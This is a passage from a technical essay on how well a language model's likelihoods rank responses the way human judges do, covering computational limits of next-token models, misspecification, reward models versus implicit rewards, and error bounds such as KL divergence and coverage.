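Converting scores to logits is infeasible on real text because it requires a sum over every continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. Converting logits to scores takes far less computation, which grows only in proportion to the response's length. Likelihood training doesn't require converting scores to logits, because the logits at its optimum already include the continuation values.

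All of this holds in function space, where q is a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every prefix and token. A network has to compute those entries from a limited number of weights. Blondel and colleagues point out that q must then both model the immediate score and estimate the value of every possible future. It must do so from the prefix alone, whereas a network that scores whole responses can process them in both directions.

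Errors in the continuation values go straight into the margins. Suppose that a network gets every second-token probability in the example right, but its estimate of W after b is too low by 2. Then ba and aa become equally probable, although their scores differ by 2, and any larger underestimate reverses their order. (Blondel and colleagues also bound the divergence that such errors can cause, a bound that belongs with the discussion of approximation error.)

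Blondel and colleagues use a 2025 theorem by Furuya and others to show that, for any tolerance, some transformer that reads only the prefix matches every required logit to within that tolerance. The theorem requires the width of the network's internal representations to grow with the vocabulary. It proves that such a network exists, but not that training would find it.

### Text that is easy to check and hard to predict

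How fast the required computation grows with the length of the text is a separate question, and the known results are negative. For example, each prompt might state a logical formula in true-or-false variables, followed by a list of values that makes the formula true, with all such lists equally likely. A complete list is easy to score by substituting the values and checking the formula. But the continuation value after the first variable is the logarithm of the number of valid lists that begin with that variable's value.

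For the formula "x₁ or x₂", three lists are valid and two of them make x₁ true, so the first value should be "true" with probability 2/3. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists, and no known method can always count the valid ones quickly. Even checking whether a valid list exists is a standard example of a hard problem.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves results of this kind. A standard next-token model does an amount of computation per token that grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so it cannot model distributions whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that. The paper also shows that such models cannot even capture these distributions well enough to solve some related decision problems that are easy in themselves. More training data and more computation during training do not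 help. A next-token model can avoid this limit if its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, but something must supply the parameters' values. Like most results about computational hardness, these depend on unproved conjectures that nearly all specialists believe.

There is no conflict with the bijection. The right table of logits exists, but no network of reasonable size can compute it.

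These are worst cases, and most prose does not resemble a logic puzzle. But people write some text in a different order from how others read it. Someone can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and publish the product followed by its factors. To predict the factors, a model would have to factor the product, whereas a judge comparing two proposed answers only has to multiply. Similarly, a mathematician writing up a proof already knows how it will end. On such text, a next-token model of any practical size may fail to match P, while a whole-response score that orders the answers correctly is easy to represent.

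*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* argues for whole-response models because many distributions are simpler to represent with one overall score than with a chain of conditional probabilities. However, generating text from these models takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues name a second alternative, next-token models with latent variables, which generate something unobserved before the text. These can sample efficiently but cannot efficiently compute the probability of a given text.

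A chat model that writes out hidden reasoning before it answers is a model of the second kind. The probability of its answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced. If half of that reasoning gives an answer probability 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the answer's probability is 0.5. There are too many possible reasoning traces to compute this average exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Extra reasoning may therefore bring a model closer to the right distribution while making its log-likelihood harder to compute. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much such traces add to what next-token models can express.

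### Two prompts that share a parameter

Misspecification can prevent agreement even in much simpler cases, where neither target is hard to compute. Networks use the same weights for many prompts, so a change that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another. Adding judges to the first section's example, in which a model cannot tell two equally common prompts apart, shows how this can prevent agreement. The model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answer a over answer b, which applies to both prompts.

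| | Frequency of a in the data | Judges who choose a |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Writers and judges agree in order on both prompts. Writers give a more often for prompt 1 and b more often for prompt 2, and most judges prefer the same answers.

As before, the likelihood optimum sets the probability of a at 0.65 for both prompts, so the log-odds are +0.62. For the preference loss, let the same parameter be the score of a minus the score of b. The model then predicts that a share s of judges choose a. Judges actually choose a in (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 of comparisons, so the average loss is −0.35 log s − 0.65 log(1 − s). This is smallest at s = 0.35, where the log-odds are −0.62.

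The likelihood optimum therefore ranks a above b for both prompts, which is wrong for prompt 2, while the preference optimum ranks b above a for both, which is wrong for prompt 1. Each is the best model in the class for its own objective, with an average loss 0.148 above the minimum for an unrestricted model. The two optima order every pair differently, even though the frequencies and the judges' majorities order every pair the same way.

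This happens because each optimum fits the prompt on which its own data are more lopsided. Writers are nearly unanimous about prompt 1 and fairly evenly divided about prompt 2, while judges are the other way round. If the majority of judges decides which response is preferred, both models have an agreement rate of 1/2. If a single judge labels each pair, the likelihood optimum agrees with the label 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The preference optimum agrees 65% of the time, and a model that got both prompts right would agree 75% of the time.

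The mix of prompts now matters too. When a class contains its target, the optimum for one prompt doesn't depend on how common the other prompts are. In this example, if prompt 1 makes up a share w of both the text and the comparisons, the probability of a is 0.4 + 0.5w at the likelihood optimum, which favours a when w is above 0.2. At the preference optimum it is 0.1 + 0.5w, which favours a only when w is above 0.8. When w is between 0.2 and 0.8, the two optima rank the options in opposite orders. A developer could change either model's ranking merely by adding text or comparisons about something else.

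Giving each prompt its own parameter would make both targets realisable and correct all the orders, but a smaller improvement is enough to correct the orders. The log-odds of the two prompts differ by 2.60 in both the data and the judges' choices. Suppose the model can represent a difference of at most D. When D is log 4, or 1.39, the likelihood optimum gives a probability of 0.8 for prompt 1 and exactly 0.5 for prompt 2. With any larger D, the second probability drops below 0.5 and both orders are right. By symmetry, the preference optimum also gets both orders right once D exceeds log 4. The orders can therefore be right even when the model class is substantially misspecified, provided that it can separate the prompts by enough.

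### Two routes to one optimum

Even if one class serves for both language models and scores, developers can use the comparisons in two ways. They can train the language model on them directly or, as in RLHF, fit a separate reward model first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions both ways lead to the same place. (The likelihood in their title is that of the judges' choices, not that of the training text.)

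They compare two classes of scores. A global reward model reads a complete response and outputs one number. A local reward model is a language model used as a scorer, where the score is the sum of its token log-probabilities. If the two classes contain the same score functions, both routes begin by choosing the same best-fitting score, which must then be log π(y | x) for some language model π in the class. The second stage of the two-stage route looks for the model ρ that maximises

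average of log π(y | x) under ρ + entropy of ρ = −KL(ρ ‖ π)

The maximum is at ρ = π, the model that direct training would have found. In the shared-parameter example, both routes end with probability 0.35 for a. The proof requires the two classes to match and optimisation to be exact, but it doesn't require the class to contain the judges' score. When the second stage penalises moving away from a starting model, Swamy and colleagues must also assume that the unrestricted optima of direct training lie within the class.

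In practice, though, the two-stage route usually gives better models. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as direct training, and its labels add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues investigated the difference on a summarisation task with Pythia models. Both routes started from the same model, already trained on example summaries, and used the same human comparisons, loss function and training settings. The reward model was the same network with one extra linear layer.

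For direct training, they applied direct preference optimisation to the human comparisons. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the language model, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the same loss to the top and bottom summaries. GPT-4o then compared the final models' summaries with human ones. These are the win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, over three training runs:

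| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Two-stage, after example summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, after direct training | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training steps don't explain the difference, because one pass of direct training and one round of two-stage training from the same start take the same number of steps. Swamy and colleagues also found that nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely changed the win rate, so the extra samples probably don't help just by making optimisation easier. Two-stage training still improved a directly trained model when the data was narrow, with all the comparisons made between the starting model's own summaries and judged by GPT-4o. This is evidence against the idea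 that reward models do better only because they can use more varied data.

The remaining explanation is that the score is simpler than the generator. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when their class also contains complicated ones. Training the reward model therefore yields a simple score, and the second stage searches only the language models that are optimal for simple scores, while direct training has to search all the language models in the class. On this view, the theorem is correct about the optimum, but the two methods produce different models when data is limited.

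The recursion of Blondel and colleagues makes this explanation more precise. A reward model must represent only r, while a generator must represent r plus the value of every continuation. When a response is a single token, it has no continuations, so the two are equally complex and two-stage training should lose its advantage.

Swamy and colleagues tested almost exactly this by asking for two-word summaries. Direct training reached a win rate of 21.9%, and adding a two-stage round raised it only to 23.2%. They also tried a task in which the score was as complicated as the generator. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary the model never sees. Direct training scored 0.354, and the model scored 0.352 after a further two-stage round.

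The second test is less convincing than the two-word test. A reward model cannot work out hidden reference summaries from comparisons, so it may have failed to help merely because it was inaccurate. The two-word test also has a limitation, since short summaries leave less room for any method to improve. The size of the reward model gives more direct support for a simple score. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, one much smaller than the generator did about as well as one of the same size, and one larger than the generator did no better.

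### Scores that follow the wording

Swamy and colleagues also found that global reward models predicted held-out choices better than local ones. Their explanation is again that a local model must learn something as complex as a generator to fit the comparisons. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They compare explicit reward models, which apply a linear layer to the network's representation of the whole response, with implicit ones, which use the previous section's score β log(π(y | x)/P₀(y | x)), where P₀ is the model that training started from.

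Their first result is that an implicit reward model can separate right answers from wrong ones without being able to produce a right answer. Suppose P₀ gives correct answers to a hard problem a total probability of one in a billion. If we multiply the probability of each correct answer by e¹⁰, which is about 22,000, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, then with β = 0.1 every correct answer scores exactly 1 higher than every incorrect one, but the new model still produces a correct answer only about once in 45,000 attempts.

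The continuation values in this example are also easy to represent. The value of a prefix relative to P₀ is the logarithm of the average factor by which its completions gained probability. As long as correct completions remain as rare as they were at the start, this value is about 0.00002, so the model can leave its token probabilities almost unchanged early on and change them only when a response is nearly complete.

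Razin and colleagues confirmed the result with Pythia-1B on a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Each prompt described a network of points and links, and a correct response listed a route that follows the links, visits each point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward model ordered 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. Yet the implicit model generated no correct routes, even for networks it had seen in training. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between scoring and generating may explain why two-stage training produces better generators, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models are worse at ranking.

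Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on particular tokens. The simplest case has responses of one token and a network whose internal representations stay fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. That layer holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the product of its vector and the representation of the prompt. For a training pair,

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = logit of y⁺ − logit of y⁻

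since the softmax denominators cancel. Training on the pair therefore moves only the vectors of y⁺ and y⁻. If the comparisons teach the model to prefer "yes" to "no", the vectors for "sure" and "nope" stay where they were, and the implicit reward gives those two words a margin of exactly zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens missing from the training pairs. An explicit reward model can, provided that the network represents "sure" much as it represents "yes".

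With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance at ordering paraphrases of its training examples. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit the same place, often its paraphrases. Likewise, lowering the probability of a rejected wording raises the probability of its paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues described this competition between wordings, and here it occurs during training. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ordered every pair correctly, while the implicit models ordered only about 2% correctly.

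They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary comparison data. The agreement rates, with ties counted as half, were as follows:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
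| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most striking, because the implicit models fell almost to chance when the same subject was worded differently. The third row shows that implicit models are not always worse. After training on chat, they did ten points better than explicit models on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues say that other factors must also be involved. They ruled out two, since the gap remained when they removed P₀ from the implicit score and when they trained explicit models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens.

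The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. The simplicity of scores may explain why the two-stage route finds better generators, and dependence on wording may explain why log-likelihoods make weaker reward models. Both concern what a network learns from a limited set of comparisons, so neither would matter if the model class contained the optimum and training reached it.

These figures don't directly measure how well a base model's log-likelihood score ranks responses, because a base model learns from far more text, in many more wordings, than any set of comparisons contains. But the models in these experiments had all been pretrained, and they still relied on wording when they learned from comparisons. Razin and colleagues also trained reward models that use the probability of a "yes" verdict as their score, and the main conclusions about explicit reward models held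 for these too. A base model's verdict probability may therefore depend less on wording than its log-likelihood score does, although the experiments covered only models trained on comparisons.

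## How approximation error limits the agreement

A real model does not reach the likelihood optimum, so its margins differ from the log-ratios of the data's frequencies. This error matters more if the model must match the judges' choice probabilities on every pair, which takes far more accuracy than ordering most typical pairs correctly.

### Three sources of excess loss

The first section divided the excess loss into a part from the model class and a part from training. The training part has two sources. First, the model in the class that best fits the training sample usually has a higher expected loss than the best model in the class, because a sample never matches the data distribution exactly. Second, training can produce a different model from the one that best fits the sample, and that difference is the optimisation error.

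In that section's example, the best model in the class gave "yes" a probability of 0.65, and training stopped at 0.60. Suppose that "yes" made up 58% of the sample. The class then accounts for 0.1484 of the excess loss, the finite sample for 0.0103 and optimisation for −0.0050. The optimisation term is negative because stopping early left the model at 0.60, which is closer to 0.65 than the 0.58 that would have fit the sample perfectly.

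On real text nobody can calculate even the total, because the entropy of the data is unknown, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out. A better model does give a lower limit. If one model's loss is 0.05 per token below another's, the weaker model's excess loss is at least 0.05 per token, or 10 nats over a response of 200 tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms.)

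### A planning task that training misses

Training can also miss a solution that the class contains. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a path-finding task. Each prompt describes a star-shaped network, in which several paths of equal length start at the center and one of them ends at the goal. The correct response lists the points from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards, since only one path leads back from the goal.

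Training always supplies the correct earlier tokens, so only the first step requires a plan. Once a model has the second point on the path, it can find each later point by looking up the link from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of model, on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training set perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as a random guess among the paths would. When given a random first step, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it was the right one.

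Suppose there are five paths, and a model guesses the first step uniformly but predicts everything else correctly. Its excess loss is log 5, or 1.61 nats, all from the token for that step. The model gives the five paths equal probability, so its margin between the right path and a wrong one is zero, and comparing the responses by probability can't identify the right one.

On some of the easier networks, the models learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier part of the correct response during training, so the model class was not always the cause of the failure. Listing the path in reverse also made the task much easier to learn. The training loss was not too high either, because the models had memorised the first steps. They could not do this with unlimited data, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the look-up shortcut would still fit the later tokens and remove most of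 the signal that could teach a model to plan. The loss on the first step would then stay high, which is an optimisation error.

Blondel and colleagues attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching the minimum, not to the objective. They cite a 2024 paper by Frydenlund that traces such failures to spurious correlations and weak supervision rather than an inherent inability to plan. This view is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's, because they accept that a correct next-token predictor always exists. Their largest transformer was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, so we can learn about a way of training from their experiment, but little about what current models can do.

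### The largest error on any token

The simplest way to bound the effect of these errors is to assume that the error on every token is small. Let ε be the largest difference between log P(a | s) and log Q(a | s) over all tokens a and prefixes s, and let T be the maximum response length. Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues uses ε to bound the error in the judges' choice probabilities. It still assumes that the writers follow the exponential rule with temperature α for the same reward the judges use.

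Let s be the true probability that judges choose y over y′, and ŝ the probability that the model's endogenous reward predicts. The total variation distance between two coin flips with these probabilities is |s − ŝ|. Both probabilities are logistic functions of a reward difference, and the slope of the logistic function, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), is at most 1/4. So |s − ŝ| is at most a quarter of the error in the reward difference.

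The true reward of a response is α log P(y | x) plus a constant for the prompt, and the endogenous reward is α log Q(y | x) plus another such constant. The constants cancel in each difference, which leaves

|s − ŝ| ≤ (α/4) × |(log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x)) − (log P(y′ | x) − log Q(y′ | x))|

Each bracket is a sum of at most T token errors, none larger than ε. The right side is therefore at most (α/4) × 2Tε, so

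|s − ŝ| ≤ αTε/2

With α = 1, T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The true worst case is only a little better, since the margin could be wrong by 4, and moving it from −2 to 2 raises the predicted probability from 0.12 to 0.88. To guarantee choice probabilities to within 0.1 at this length, ε would have to be 0.001. A smaller α also lowers the bound, but it shrinks the reward differences, so the judges come closer to choosing at random.

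In practice ε is far above 0.01, because it covers every token after every prefix. If a token's probability after some prefix is one in a billion in the data and one in a million under the model, that token alone makes ε at least 6.9. However, the bound assumes that every error pushes the margin the same way. If the errors were independent, averaged zero and had a typical size of 0.01, two responses of 200 tokens would typically have a margin error of about 0.2, which would change the choice probability by at most about 0.05. But some errors are systematic. If the model gives a common formatting token slightly too little probability, the error recurs each time the token occurs, and these errors add up.

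The same argument gives a rule for order. The model's margin differs from the true log-ratio by at most 2Tε, so

if log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x) > 2Tε, the model ranks y above y′

At 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the log-ratio must exceed 4, so one response must be more than about 55 times as frequent as the other. Two long responses can easily differ by this much, since the log-probability of each is a sum of hundreds of terms. When the true log-ratio is well above the threshold, the model's choice probabilities are also close to the true ones. For example, if the true log-ratio is 10, the model's is at least 6, and with α = 1 the corresponding probabilities are 0.99995 and at least 0.9975.

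### Errors in logits

Blondel and colleagues measure error in logits. They consider a score for whole responses and the table of logits that reproduces its distribution exactly. If no logit of an actual model differs from this table by more than δ, then

KL divergence ≤ 2Tδ

in either direction. The factor of 2T is easy to explain. Changing every logit by at most δ changes the logarithm of the softmax denominator by at most δ too, so each log-probability changes by at most 2δ, and a response contains at most T tokens.

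Logit error can exaggerate how wrong a model is. The shift of 40 in the endogenous reward example changed no probability, but it would count as a logit error of 40. Without such shifts, the two measures are close, because log-probabilities are one valid choice of logits. The main difference is that the theorem of Li and colleagues limits the error on every pair, while a bound on the KL divergence limits an average over responses.

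The average error can be tiny even when the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful. By a standard expansion, the divergence between two softmax distributions is half the variance of the logit changes, taken under a distribution between the two. Changes no larger than δ have a variance of at most δ², so the divergence is at most δ²/2 per token and Tδ²/2 per response. With T = 200 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.01 nats, compared with 4 from the linear bound. The same calculation holds with ε in place of δ. An error of 0.01 therefore keeps the response distribution as a whole very close to the data, even though it guarantees almost nothing about individual choice probabilities.

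### What a small excess loss protects

Because excess loss is an average, it gives no protection to a particular rare pair. Suppose that two responses have probabilities of 2 and 1 in a million, and a model swaps them while getting everything else right. Its excess loss is

0.000002 × log(2/1) + 0.000001 × log(1/2) = 0.0000007

A model could rank over 1,400 such pairs in the wrong order while adding less than 0.001 nats in total to its loss. Nearly every response longer than a few words is at least this rare as an exact string.

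A small excess loss does protect most pairs of responses that come from the data, provided that their frequencies are far enough apart. The derivation uses only standard inequalities. Define the error on a response as

X(y) = log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x)

Suppose y and y′ are drawn from the data for the same prompt, and y is more frequent, with a log-ratio of at least m. If the model reverses or ties the pair, its own margin is zero or negative, so X(y) − X(y′) is at least m. The sum of the absolute errors, |X(y)| + |X(y′)|, is then also at least m. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches m is at most its average divided by m. The chance of drawing a pair with this log-ratio that the model reverses or ties is therefore at most twice the average of |X|, divided by m.

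The average of X over the data is the KL divergence. The average of |X| can be larger, because positive and negative errors cancel in the first average and add up in the second. The excess is twice the average size of the negative errors, where the model gives a response more probability than the data do. There log(Q/P) ≤ Q/P − 1, and averaging the right side over these responses gives the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Putting the pieces together,

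average of |X| ≤ KL + 2√(KL/2) = KL + √(2KL)

chance of a flip ≤ 2(KL + √(2KL))/m

For a KL divergence of 0.02 and m = 5, the bound is 2 × 0.22/5 = 0.088. It limits the share of all pairs that both have a log-ratio of at least 5 and are in the wrong order. If only half of all pairs have a log-ratio that large, the share of those in the wrong order could be up to twice the bound. The bound also holds when the KL divergence is averaged over prompts, because the square root is concave.

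This limits how much approximation error can change the rate of agreement with judges. On pairs drawn from the data, the rate differs from its value at the optimum by at most the chance of a flip plus the share of pairs with a log-ratio below m. If 10% of pairs have a log-ratio below 5 and the divergence is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.19. Approximation error can raise the rate as well as lower it, because flipping a pair that the data's frequencies rank against the judges' preference brings the model into agreement with them.

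### Pairs that come from elsewhere

Judged pairs often consist of responses written by other models. The derivation above never used the independence of the two responses, only the fact that each one, taken by itself, follows the data distribution. If no response is more than C times as common in the judged pairs as in the data, the average of |X| grows by a factor of at most C, and

chance of a flip ≤ 2C(KL + √(2KL))/m

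With C = 10, the bound of 0.088 becomes 0.88, and with C = 12 it exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. C can be very large because it applies to whole responses. If the judged responses come from a model that makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as probable as in the data, a response can be 190 million times as common among them as in the data. If they include a response that never occurs in the data, no finite C is large enough. A different mix of prompts raises C in the same way.

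The swapped pair above is an extreme case. Its two responses make up three millionths of the data, and the model's excess loss is only 0.0000007, but the model would get every pair wrong on a test set that contained only this pair.

Selecting from a model's own samples causes a milder shift. Best-of-N sampling cannot produce any response more than N times as often as the model does, so C is at most N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study how errors in a learned reward affect this kind of selection. They measure the error by how often the learned and true rewards rank two responses from the same model differently, counting a tie under only one reward as half a disagreement. Unlike squared error, this measure does not change when the reward is multiplied by a positive number.

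Sriraman and Block prove that if the pairwise error is small, best-of-N sampling achieves the best possible win rate guarantee for a suitable N. If N is too large, it tends to select responses that the learned reward overrates. They prevent this with a variant that penalises candidates that are too improbable under the original model. So a low flip rate on typical pairs is useful for choosing between a few candidates, but less so as the number of candidates grows.

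### How close the win rate stays to one half

A model exactly at the likelihood optimum has a win rate of one half against the data, for judges without position bias. The corresponding result for an imperfect model takes one step. Let w(y) again be the win rate of a fixed response y against the data. Its average over P is one half, so

win rate of Q − 1/2 = sum over y of (Q(y | x) − P(y | x)) × w(y)

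Since w(y) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when w is 1 wherever Q is greater than P and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance. The same argument gives the limit in the other direction, and Pinsker's inequality finishes the proof:

|win rate − 1/2| ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.02 keeps the win rate between 0.4 and 0.6. Even an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which makes the bound on the win rate's distance from one half √(2/2) = 1. That distance can never exceed one half, so the bound doesn't restrict the win rate. The same is already true at 50 tokens, where the bound is one half.

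The following limits apply to responses of 200 tokens drawn from the data:

| Excess loss per token | Excess loss per response | Flips at a log-ratio of 5 or more | Flips at a log-ratio of 20 or more | Distance of win rate from one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2 | no limit | 0.40 | no limit |

Length affects the last two columns differently. Longer responses accumulate more excess loss, but their log-ratios may also be larger, which can offset the added loss in the limit on flips. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token and the log-ratio is 0.1 per token, that limit falls from 0.40 at 200 tokens to 0.26 at 2,000. The limit on the win rate has no comparable offset.

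A model can write well even when the bound is empty. Two distributions over long texts can barely overlap just because one uses slightly different phrasing. If judges don't care about that difference, the win rate would stay near one half, but the excess loss doesn't measure what judges care about.

### Coverage

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that handles length better. For a number N, the coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times as probable under the data as under the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better. In terms of the errors above, the coverage profile is the probability that X is at least log N, whereas the KL divergence is the average of X. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, since it takes about N samples to find a response whose probability the model underestimates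 by a factor of N.

A small KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

coverage profile at N ≤ KL/log(N/e)

The proof uses the quantity X − 1 + e⁻ˣ, which is never negative. The average of e⁻ˣ over the data is the average of Q/P, which is at most 1, so the quantity's average is at most the KL divergence. Wherever X is at least log N, the quantity is at least log N − 1 = log(N/e). By Markov's inequality, when N > e, the probability that X is at least log N is therefore at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e).

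The same quantity gives a tighter bound on the chance of a flip for pairs with a large log-ratio. A flip at log-ratio m requires an absolute error of at least m/2 on one of the two responses, so its chance is at most 2KL/(m/2 − 1 + e^(−m/2)). For a divergence of 0.02 and m = 5, this bound is 0.025, compared with 0.088 for the earlier one.

Coverage can protect the order of pairs even when the KL divergence is too large to help. A flip needs the model to underrate the better response by a factor of N or else to overrate the worse one by a factor of more than eᵐ/N. The coverage profile limits the first. The second needs no training at all, because Q/P has an average of at most 1 over the data, so by Markov's inequality at most one response in K can have a ratio of K or more. Hence, for two responses drawn from the data,

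chance of a flip ≤ 2 × (coverage profile at N) + 2N/eᵐ

If the profile at N = 150 is 0.02, at most 5.4% of pairs both have a log-ratio of 10 or more and are in the wrong order. The formula for this bound does not include length.

Whether coverage stays good as responses get longer depends on training. Chen and colleagues first show that KL divergence can grow with response length. They construct a one-parameter class of models for which any method of choosing a model from the class can produce a divergence of at least T/(4n) with probability at least 0.25, where T is the response length in tokens and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each, this lower bound is 0.05 nats.

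A simpler case shows why the KL divergence is so sensitive. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 in the data. A sample of 1,000 responses misses it 37% of the time, and a model that fits such a sample exactly gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the data.

Their main theorem generalises this case to models that maximise the likelihood of the training sample, provided that the class contains the data distribution. It bounds the coverage profile by the sum of two terms. The first reflects how hard it is to choose precisely among the models in the class, and shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. The second reflects rare responses that the sample may have missed. Neither term multiplies the error by the length of the response, although the class may become more complex as length grows. For a simple linear class, the bound grows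 only with the logarithm of length.

Experiments on a synthetic graph-reasoning task fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not grow with it. Divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage better predicted whether one of N samples would be correct. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best choice, so Chen and colleagues propose selecting checkpoints by a tournament based on coverage.

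Optimisation can bring the dependence on length back. Chen and colleagues analyse linear models trained in a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. For any fixed step size, there is a case where the bound on coverage must include a term proportional to length. Prompts produce adjustments of different sizes, so a step size small enough to be stable on some prompts is too small to make progress on others. Dividing each adjustment by roughly its own size removes the dependence on length. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does something loosely similar.

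### Longer responses from a class that is too small

The results on length also change when the class does not contain the data distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the two cases in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* using the Hellinger distance, whose square is the sum over all responses of (√P − √Q)². Total variation distance never exceeds the Hellinger distance, so a small Hellinger distance also keeps the win rate near one half.

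When the class does contain the data distribution, a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues, which Rohatgi and colleagues restate, bounds the squared Hellinger distance after n examples by 2 log(M/δ)/n. Here M is the number of models in the class and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.058. So if text is scored for quality between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most 0.058 below the data's, regardless of response length.

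This guarantee no longer holds under misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best model in the class has a squared distance of at most ε² from the data, but likelihood training chooses one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, capped at a constant. More data and perfect optimisation do not help, because the model that maximises likelihood is not the one closest to the data.

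An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 99% of responses consist of 200 a's and 1% consist of 200 b's, and that every model in the class draws all its tokens independently with the same probability of b. At the likelihood optimum, this probability is 0.01, the share of b's in the data. The model then generates 200 a's 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, and almost all its other responses are mixtures that never occur in the data. Its total variation distance from the data is 0.87. A model that almost never generated b would have a distance of about 0.01, but its likelihood would be lower because it would incur a large penalty on each of the 200 tokens in every response of b's. With responses of 10 tokens, the distance at the likelihood optimum would be 0.10.

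This is the usual worry about compounding errors, which Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate with the same numbers. A 1% chance of error at each of 200 tokens makes at least one error very likely. If judges always reject responses that mix a's and b's and are indifferent between the two pure responses, the model's win rate against the data is 0.07. Yet the model still ranks 200 a's above 200 b's, as the data do. A model class that is too small can therefore make a model's own responses worse without changing how it ranks existing ones.

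Rohatgi and colleagues then show that another training method could do better in principle, keeping the error within a constant factor of the best in the class at any length, but the known method requires an impractical search. In the worst case, any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token leads to an error of order T times the best in the class. Even for linear models, no efficient algorithm can make this factor grow much more slowly than a power of T, under a standard assumption from cryptography. With only two possible tokens, one can divide the factor by any chosen constant by using more computation.

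### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reward

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning corrects the compounding errors of imitation and can remove much of the dependence on length. A second theorem in their paper bounds how far a base model, and the model that results from maximising its endogenous reward, fall short of the writers in average true reward. The bound for the base model is (√2/2) × T(T + 1)ε, which grows with the square of length, and the bound for the new model is 2αTε, which grows in proportion to length.

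The conclusion that the base model does worse does not follow, because both results are upper bounds and the theorem gives no lower bound on the base model's shortfall. With T = 200, ε = 0.01 and α = 1, the bound for the base model is 284, although the total reward in this setting cannot exceed 200. The quadratic inequality from the section on logits gives a much tighter bound under the same assumption. The KL divergence is at most Tε²/2 = 0.01, so the total variation distance is at most 0.071, and the shortfall is at most 200 × 0.071 = 14. This is still more than the theorem's bound of 4 for the new model, but much of the apparent quadratic growth came from the method of proof.

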